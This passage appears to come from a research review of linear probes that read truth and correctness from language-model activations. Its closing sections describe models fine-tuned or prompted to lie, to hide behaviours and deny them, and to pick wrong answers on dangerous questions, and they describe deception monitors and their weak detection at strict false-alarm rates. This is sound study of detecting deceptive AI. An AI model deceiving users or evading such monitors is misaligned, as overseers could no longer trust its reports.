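Poulis and colleagues tested how far a truth direction extends beyond recalling facts by building tasks that require increasing numbers of steps. The arithmetic tasks were equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". False equations were off by at most 10, so they weren't obviously wrong. The counting tasks used the same cities as the factual ones: "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

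Truth became readable much later in the network for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, and probes read it less accurately. A probe fitted to statements about how many of two cities are in a country was almost perfect, but a new probe fitted to statements about five cities had an AUROC of only 0.82. Nearly all of the drop occurred between two cities and three. The model can check two cities separately, much as it would for a sentence with "and", but three seem to require counting.

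Transfer between these tasks was worse. The two-city probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, and a probe fitted to equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. But at layer 25, a probe fitted to equations with one operation averaged 0.96 on plain, negated and joined statements about cities. Arithmetic and geography can therefore share a direction when the tasks in both are easy.

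These failures may occur because the model represents the correctness of a long calculation along a different direction, or because it has not worked out whether the equation is correct by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case no probe could find the answer there. The 0.82 for five-city lists shows that some information was present, so the second explanation is incomplete, at least for counting. But Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and they note that the harder statements are also longer. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may verify more steps before the full stop.

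### Asking the model to judge

Most truth probes read activations from a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put each statement between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:", and read the activation at the colon. For simple facts, the truth direction from these prompts was almost perpendicular to the one from bare statements. In some layers, probes fitted to bare statements lost much of their accuracy when applied to the prompts. Rewording the instruction, for example to request an answer of TRUE or FALSE, changed the direction only slightly.

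In control experiments, replacing the colon with a full stop made hardly any difference, but leaving out the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the original. A nonsense opening, "Green table running bright.", followed by the statement and "Answer:", also moved the direction, though less than the real question did. So the shift depends on both the "Answer" cue and the question. At the cue, the model is about to give its verdict, so the activation there probably reflects the word it will output as well as the truth of the statement.

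The instructions also helped some probes generalize. At layer 25, the average AUROC of the one-operation arithmetic probe on statements about cities rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred poorly without instructions, reached 0.96. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed poor. In the Gemma models, mainly the probes trained on counting and tested on simple facts improved, so the effect of an instruction may differ between model families.

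### Unusual wording and irrelevant context

Rewording a statement without changing its meaning should not change whether it is true. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes to each altered dataset, so a low score could not result from fitting a probe only to normal text.

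The unfamiliarity of each version was measured by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the AUROC of probes on Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell steadily as perplexity rose. The same happened in all four model families tested, even on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Translation lowered AUROC more than the translated text's perplexity would predict. The probes' ability to separate true from false statements fell fastest in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

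Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's knowledge itself depends on familiar phrasing. Some of the loss may have a simpler cause, since a typo in a name or a poor machine translation can make a statement's meaning unclear. Asking the model whether a statement was true also became less accurate, and for Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, its accuracy fell faster than the probes' did.

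Other text in the prompt also affects a probe's output. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight, each followed by an answer marked "correct" or "incorrect". Some versions began with relevant premises, for instance that New York is in the northern hemisphere. A probe should respond to such a premise but not to an unrelated one or to a string of random characters.

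They divided the change caused by an irrelevant premise by the change caused by the relevant one. The ideal ratio is 0, and a ratio of 1 means both have the same effect. In Llama2-7b, one logistic-regression probe fitted to questions without premises was 92% accurate when relevant premises were present, but its ratio was 0.85 for unrelated premises and 0.89 for random characters. A probe fitted at the same layer to questions with relevant premises had lower ratios, 0.56 and 0.43, but irrelevant text still had around half the effect of relevant text.

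The models could either accept each premise as stated or judge it by what they had learned in training. Schouten and colleagues tested which they did by labelling premises "incorrect" instead of "correct". In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the label affected the answer's truth score more in the instruction-tuned version than in the base model. This suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to accept what the prompt asserts, even when it conflicts with what the model learned earlier.

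They also changed Llama2-13b's activations directly, moving a premise towards "false" along the truth direction. Truth scores then fell by up to about ten percentage points for answers that followed from the premise, and rose for answers that contradicted it. The model therefore seems to use one statement's position along this direction when it evaluates the next. A truth score read in context is better understood as a measure of the statement's truth given the preceding text.

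### Statements that are neither true nor false

All the probes so far divide statements into true and false, which leaves no category for requests, unfinished sentences or claims about things that don't exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku". Neither place is real, so a model can have no evidence for or against the claim, but a difference-in-means probe can still give such sentences confident scores.

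A score of 0.5 from a two-way probe is no easier to interpret. The model may lack the relevant knowledge, the probe may have had too little training, or the sentence may have no truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace the problem to the assumption that support for a statement and support for its negation always add up to 1. They define three cases, using a threshold ζ above 0.5:

- true, if the model's knowledge supports the statement to at least ζ
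- false, if it supports the negation to at least ζ
- neither, if both fall below ζ

With ζ at 0.8, for example, a statement with support of 0.3 and a negation with support of 0.2 would count as neither.

Their method trains separate linear probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combines them into one classifier. It uses the activations at all of a statement's tokens, not just the full stop, and learns which ones carry the signal. A further step, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples held back from training to estimate how reliable each score is, and lets the classifier abstain when the evidence is weak.

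Across 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal distinct from those for true and false. The signals for true and false were not always mirror images, although a single truth direction would require them to be. The strongest signals were often in the third quarter of a model's layers. A linear probe may not be enough for some models trained further on human feedback.

But a "neither" probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar names, without the model representing that a claim lacks a truth value. A later study by Samantha Dies and colleagues, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), is relevant here because it uses two kinds of "neither" statement: claims about invented things, which no model can have seen, and claims from well-known fiction. Dies and colleagues fitted a linear probe to separate true statements from all others. They then grouped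 the "neither" statements with the true ones, refitted the probe, and measured how many of its classifications of other statements changed.

Relabelling the unfamiliar claims moved the boundary much more than relabelling the fictional ones. Fictional claims seem to occupy a separate region that a probe can assign to either side without changing how it classifies the rest, while unfamiliar claims are mixed in with ordinary facts. A truth direction therefore depends partly on what its designer counts as "not true", especially when claims are unfamiliar to the model.

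### One general direction or many specific ones?

Some researchers interpret the failures above as evidence that models have many separate notions of truth, each tied to a task. Others believe that a general direction exists but that probes trained on narrow data miss it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) supports the second view with an experiment on a wide range of tasks. A logistic-regression probe fitted only to TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. Liu and colleagues then fitted probes to 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, which came from three kinds of task absent from the training data: answering short questions, summarizing, and completing a story or sentence.

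| Method, on unseen kinds of task | LLaMA2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | LLaMA2-13b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% | 59.1% | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression on 41 datasets | 69.2% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Difference in means on 41 datasets | 70.5% | 77.1% | 73.9% |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The variety of the training data therefore seems to matter more than the amount, as we would expect if each dataset has its own misleading clues and truth is what they have in common. The probes still misclassified about a quarter to a third of the examples. They may also have learned something about GPT-4's style, since it wrote many of the false answers.

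Probes trained on narrow data can also transfer well. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, some of them negated, and applied them to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. These probes ranked right answers above wrong ones better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adding incorrect worked examples to the prompt barely changed the results. The contrast with the TruthfulQA probe suggests that clear, uncontroversial statements make better training data than questions designed to mislead.

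*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model can have both general and specific truth directions. The study used Llama-3.3-70B and five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical behavior. A probe fitted to any one of the five worked well on the other four, but failed on two kinds of lying. For one of these, answers that the model had changed to agree with a user, the AUROC was about 0.55. A single probe fitted to all the data did well on all of it.

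Success after joint training is weaker evidence for a general direction than transfer to a type of statement left out of training. Suppose a model marked the truth of definitions in one entry of its activations and honesty towards users in another. A probe trained on both kinds of text could classify them by adding the two entries, even though nothing in the model represented both. Transfer is harder to explain in this way. Judged by transfer, there is good evidence of a shared direction for the five types of truth but none for the lies.

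To look for directions specific to one type of text, the researchers fitted a probe to all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had removed several general directions. Probes fitted to what remained were accurate on their own type of text and close to chance on the others. Bürger and colleagues had similarly found that true and false statements about cities were still separable after they removed both t_G and t_P. However, these remaining differences may have nothing to do with truth. Garg found with number comparisons that wording alone can be enough to predict the labels, and a language model wrote most of the statements in the newer study, so each type could contain its own wording clues.

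Geometry has supplied another argument for many directions, since probes for different tasks often point in very different directions, and those for correct answers can be nearly perpendicular. But ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, including those along which activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

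similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

The weighted similarity of two probes is the correlation between their scores on the same test data. If the first two entries of every activation are equal, for example, probes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but give identical scores, so their weighted similarity is 1. Across pairs of datasets, weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is not very surprising, because a probe whose scores match those of an accurate probe must be accurate too. But since perpendicular probes can give the same scores, a right angle between two truth directions is poor evidence that the model represents two kinds of truth.

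The case for a general direction is therefore strongest for short statements of familiar fact, using activations read after the middle layers of a fairly capable model. Under these conditions, probes transfer to subjects, negated statements and several types of truth they weren't trained on. Nobody has shown the same for claims that take several steps to check. Herrmann and Levinstein count uniformity across subjects among their conditions for calling a representation a belief.

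The evidence that models use a general truth direction is weaker than the evidence that researchers can read one. In the steering experiments from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, directions specific to one type of data raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction came partly from data about agreeing with users, which may have made it a poor fit for a test of factual recall. The model may also be using only the specific directions, in which case the general one is a combination that exists only in the probe.

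## Do activations hold knowledge that the model's answers leave out?

Probes can correctly classify statements that the model gets wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, for example, was more accurate than OPT-6.7b's own labels. Several researchers have concluded from such gaps that language models contain knowledge that their answers leave out. A model could give false answers deliberately, but it could also contain a fact and fail to produce it.

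A probe can also be more accurate than the model's answers even if the activations hold no hidden facts. The researcher may have worded the question in a way the model handles badly, or the final answer may discard information that the output probabilities contain. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when "yes" is right and 0.6 when "no" is right. It answers "yes" every time, but choosing "yes" only when its probability is above 0.75 would get every question right. A probe learns its threshold from labels, so it would be more accurate than the answers even if it used only the output probabilities.

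A probe can also learn facts from its labels. For example, a probe trained on county unemployment rates could learn that unemployment is high in a certain region, then predict each county's rate using only the county's location from the model's activations. A convincing test therefore compares the probe with the model's best answers and output probabilities on the same questions, and keeps the tested facts out of the probe's training data.

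### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built these conditions into a definition of hidden knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, give each answer a score, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

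The three external scores were the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability the model gives the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

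| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8. But it gives all six answers, even "Volvo Buses", scores below the usual threshold of 0.5, so it would classify every one as wrong if applied to each answer separately.

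The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it never came up. The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and type of question. On average, it beat the best external score by 40% (a K of 0.7 rather than 0.5, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where P(True) did much better than the other two external scores.

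To stop the probe from learning the tested facts, they removed the test questions from its training data. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, since learning that A is married to B also answers "Who is B married to?" They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model already answered correctly, so that it would learn to recognise facts the model knew rather than pick up new facts from the labels.

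This last choice may have unintentionally helped the probe. The correct training answers always matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling, so the probe may have learned to favor neatly written names. That probably explains only part of the result, because many of the wrong answers in the test must have been neatly written too.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The hidden knowledge is less useful when the model doesn't generate the correct answer. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

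### Miscalibrated answers

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined individual cases where a probe and the model's answer disagreed. The study fitted linear probes to two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions or claims with two possible answers. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J of the probes, the model's answers, and a weighted average of their probabilities.

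| Data | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If the model often knew the right answer but gave another, the probe would often be confidently right when the model's answer was confidently wrong. This was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where either the probe or the model had low confidence in most disagreements. The probes and the models' answers also did well on different questions, which is why averaging the two helped on SciQ. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When a probe gave an answer a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time, but the models' own probabilities were not this reliable on BoolQ or CREAK.

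Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, where GPT-J's answers were no better than chance. This suggests that the prompt failed to get the model to judge the claims at all. Liu and colleagues think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK.

The probes had also learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it did better than the probe on the original model by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but worse by 1.7% on BoolQ.

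### Predicting a model's own errors

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely and trained probes to predict which answers were wrong. They found the strongest signal at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than at the end of the reply, where earlier studies had usually looked. The table compares the AUROC of their probes with the best of several scores based on output probabilities or P(True).

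| Model and data | Best output score | Probe at end of question | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, pronouns and stereotypes | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, pronouns and stereotypes | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

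The third column shows that much of the signal is present before the model writes anything. At that point, a probe can only identify which questions the model tends to get wrong. In the pronoun task, for instance, it might learn to recognise sentences that go against a gender stereotype. Predicting that an answer is probably wrong doesn't identify the right one, so Gekhman and colleagues rank answers to the same question.

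Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test in which the probe chose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, and it rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions that Mistral-7B usually got wrong. Part of that larger gain comes from how the questions were grouped. If a group includes only questions where the model's most frequent answer is wrong, choosing that answer scores zero, so no other rule can do worse.

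Later studies measure how much activations add to what a detector can learn from the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The remaining signal could not be recovered from the output, so it could help catch errors that the model makes confidently. Orgad and colleagues had earlier found that probes rarely did better than output probabilities alone when tested on new datasets.

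*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combines several output measures into one baseline and then adds activations. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Probes alone did well on that task, but so did the baseline, and for Qwen a predictor given only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.98.

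A baseline can also use the question alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than features of the prompt, including a rough category of difficulty. For the most obscure questions, they did 2.5 points worse. Both differences are within the variation between test runs. The paper contrasts correctness with refusal. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so the activations must contain that information. Correctness also depends on facts about the world, which the model might not represent.

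Another way to check whether a model has private knowledge is to compare its activations with another model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict, from activations on a question, whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, other models' activations worked about as well as the model's own. The researchers suspect that models mostly get the same questions right and wrong, which could hide a real advantage of using the model's own activations.

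These probes may detect recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish errors that draw on real associations with a subject, such as giving a politician's birthplace as the city where they made their career, from errors that don't. Activations for the first kind largely overlap with those for correct answers, so standard detectors miss these errors. Errors of the second kind form separate clusters and are easy to detect. A probe that works mainly on the second kind is useful for showing that the model has little to recall about the subject, but it doesn't show that the model contains the correct answer.

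### County and company statistics

Economic statistics are a harder test of what a model has stored, because figures such as a small company's total assets rarely appear in writing. In the Bank of England working paper *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) fitted linear regressions to the activations of open models to estimate figures for counties, such as unemployment, and for firms, such as total assets. The regression estimates were more accurate than the models' own answers.

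A few dozen labelled examples were often enough, especially for less common statistics. The result held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before it answers. The activations also helped fill gaps in existing datasets. Regressions fitted to larger areas usually estimated figures for smaller areas within them better than the models' answers did.

These results show that activations are useful for estimating statistics, but they don't show that the model has stored each figure. A regression could estimate a county's unemployment well by combining its location, size and main industries, using weights learned from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark faced the same problem with latitude, which a probe could have estimated from a place's country.

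One experiment partly answers this objection. Buckmann and colleagues also trained a regression on labels for other statistics and applied it to a statistic for which they had no labels. *Revealing economic facts* reports that these estimates, too, can be more accurate than the model's answers. The labels can't have revealed the target figures in this case, but they could still have taught the regression which general features, such as wealth or size, are associated with many statistics.

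### The size of numbers

The answer to "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" doesn't depend on obscure facts. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on such pairs. First they fitted a linear regression to the activation at the last token of each number, to predict the number's base-2 logarithm. They define relative error as

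2^(median distance between predicted and true logarithm) − 1.

For Mistral-7B, a single direction recovered numbers written as ordinary decimals and in scientific notation with an error of about 2.3%, so half of the readings for 580 would fall between 567 and 593. On numbers in scientific papers the error was 19.06%, so the range would be 487 to 691. The 2.3% error also depends on the narrow format of the prompts. A probe fitted only to ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe fitted only to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary decimals.

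Even an error of 2.3% is too large to separate 570 from 580 reliably. Yuchi and colleagues therefore fitted a second set of probes at the end of the prompt to predict directly which number was larger. These probes were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, while the models' answers were right only 50% to 70%.

The probe may have done some of the comparing itself. If the activation at the end of the prompt contained the logarithms of both numbers, the probe could subtract one from the other with a weighted sum, and the sign would show which number was larger. In four of the seven models, however, the probe was much more accurate on close pairs than estimates of the numbers' sizes or their ratio would have allowed. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that these models probably compare the numbers internally.

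The prompt also contributed a lot to the models' low scores. It contained one worked example whose answer was the second number, and Llama-2-7B then always chose the second number. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, it always chose the first. It was copying the position of the example's answer, so its own answers gave no information about what it represented internally. Every model improved with more examples, up to about five, although the open models stayed near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was right 94% of the time with a single example.

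Fine-tuning the open models on the comparisons used to train the probes removed most of the gap between the models' answers and the probes. The average accuracy of the answers rose from 57% to 92%, compared with 96% for the probes on the original models. When the fine-tuning also trained each model to improve the probe's accuracy, the answers reached 95%. Better internal comparisons therefore seem to improve the answers, though one Llama model's answers got slightly worse with the added training. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the 92% doesn't prove that the original could have answered as well with a better prompt.

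### A large gap that mostly disappeared

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest gaps. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct answer. They then averaged these differences over all the questions to get a difference-in-means direction, and the method chooses the answer that scores highest along it. Subtracting the activation for a question presented without an answer instead worked much worse, because the resulting direction mainly registered that some answer was present.

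The direction raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 48% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. On TruthfulQA, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4%. Directions for different tasks were often nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10 in the Llama model. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models represent several independent kinds of correctness and that much of this information does not reach their answers.

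The baseline in these comparisons scored each option separately, by the average log-probability of its words given only the question. A correct answer in unusual words could therefore score lower than a wrong one in common words. Results on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural continuation of a text, suggested that the choice of baseline affected the comparisons. Word probability suits that task well, and directions fitted to HellaSwag itself did worse than the baseline in two of three models. The method also did not improve accuracy on answers that a model had written freely. Using the ARC direction to choose among five such answers to trivia questions gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's first choice.

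Armstrong and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The new version covers 12 models instead of five and uses a stronger baseline, in which the model sees lettered options and chooses a letter. The direction did worse than the best baseline of this kind on every test except TruthfulQA. These results replace the earlier ones, in which the gains on factual questions came mainly from asking the models in a way that understated what they could answer.

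TruthfulQA is weak evidence for hidden knowledge because its correct answers are often the cautious ones, and a few dozen labels can be enough to train a probe to pick cautious answers. In the first version, a direction fitted to ARC improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models, while one fitted to TruthfulQA itself improved it by about 38 to 45. The difference may arise because fitting a direction to TruthfulQA's labels captures patterns specific to that test.

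The stronger baseline doesn't affect the finding of perpendicular directions, but here too, right angles are poor evidence for independent kinds of correctness.

The revision is also relevant to Gekhman and colleagues' results, which are otherwise the best evidence for hidden knowledge. All three of their external scores judge one answer at a time. Asking the model to choose among several candidate answers might narrow the gap there too, but this could not explain why the model never generated some of the correct answers in 1,000 attempts.

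## What happens to the truth signal when a model lies, plays a role or is trained on falsehoods?

To check whether a probe reads truth or only predicts the model's answer, researchers need cases where the model gives a false answer to a question it could have answered correctly. They have produced such cases by fine-tuning models on errors, telling them to lie and giving them characters to play.

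### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They used eight base models and 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. In addition problems, the "Bob" rule is to accept a result only if its first digit is one too high, so "21 + 34 = 65" counts as true. In questions about capitals, the rule is to treat the most populous city in a region as its capital.

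The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model outputs the correct answer, so a probe could learn to track either the truth or the model's output. Questions on which Alice and Bob disagree show which one it learned. An AUROC of 1 on those questions means the probe tracks the truth, and 0 means it tracks Bob's answers.

The probes mostly tracked the truth in the middle layers, but some tracked the model's output in later layers. The later layers still contained the correct answer, since a probe fitted to Bob's prompts with correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862 in the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice. But a probe fitted only to Alice's prompts no longer reliably detected it on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's above-chance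 AUROC. This rule requires no examples of Bob's errors, which nobody would have in real use.

In the hardest test, they fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success as

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a ceiling of 0.87 and a floor of 0.53. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers.

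| Method | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Difference in means, corrected by the covariance matrix | 60% |
| CCS | 54% |
| First principal component of contrast pairs | 54% |

Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. CCS and principal components rarely followed Bob's answers, but when Mallen and colleagues fitted them to all the prompts, including Bob's, their shares fell sharply, to 15% for CCS and 36% for principal components. This is a weakness in methods intended for questions that nobody can label.

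Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers without deciding what the right answer was. They recorded probe outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new set of outputs lay from that pattern. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

Quirky models are an imperfect stand-in for liars. Several of the prompts ask what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks that Los Angeles is the capital of California, so "Yes" correctly reports Bob's opinion. Some of Bob's rules also depend on the truth, because a model can hardly check whether the first digit of a sum is one too high without working out the sum. In those cases, the truth may have stayed readable because the model needed it to produce the error.

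### Detecting lies at a fixed false-alarm rate

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built a probe for strategic deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses the probe's training design with a smaller Llama model. Both examples in each training pair contain the same true fact, cut off five words before the end, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one example and deceptive in the other. The probe is trained only on the activations over the unfinished fact, which could still end truthfully or falsely.

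The Apollo researchers set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies unrelated to deception, and reported that it then caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code. A reply's score is the average of its tokens' scores, but the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens across all the replies. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

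A high AUROC can hide this kind of weakness because it averages over all thresholds, while a monitor has to use a strict one. A probe for falsified information in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of what Google's Gemini had done, so the probe was tested on one model's representation of another model's falsification. That representation may not resemble the state of a model that is itself lying.

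Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that they were fine-tuned to tell. For the first kind, they combined trivia questions with 64 system prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the second, they trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One model treats every user as a woman. It uses the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

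The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The follow-up probe reads the activation where the model answers "Did you lie?". The third detector uses only the model's output probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, not its activations.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
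|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning explains only part of this drop. Apollo's probe also performed at chance when a base model received the secret about gender as an instruction, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. Another language model that read the trained liars' written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where that reasoning revealed the hidden behavior.

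A low score may also mean that the model wasn't lying. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex, with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of trained liars from earlier work and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They checked their own models with tasks outside the training data. The models with a secret about gender relied on it in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that any such check is circular. Proving that a model is lying requires a working lie detector, so the test can include only lies that at least one method can detect.

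The same doubt affects Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kieron Kretschmar and three colleagues released in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo's probe was close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes some of these settings. In one, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it says the opposite of what it has consistently said about itself. In a third, models choose wrong answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions. Cooney and colleagues' automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies in this third setting, so some of the poor results may come from errors in the benchmark.

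### A false statement or an intention to deceive?

People can say false things by mistake or deceive with carefully chosen truths, so a direction for falsehood should respond to the statement, while a direction for deception should respond to the intention behind it. The two examples in each of Apollo's training pairs contain the same true words, so the difference between them cannot be whether those words are true. It is meant to be the model's intention, but it could also be a trace of the word "deceptive" in the system prompt.

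Bajwa and Poesio test their probes on two kinds of data. In the first, the answers are identical and only the situation described in the system prompt makes them honest or deceptive, so a probe that used the answer alone could do no better than chance. In the second, the situation is the same and the answers differ, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the false answer.

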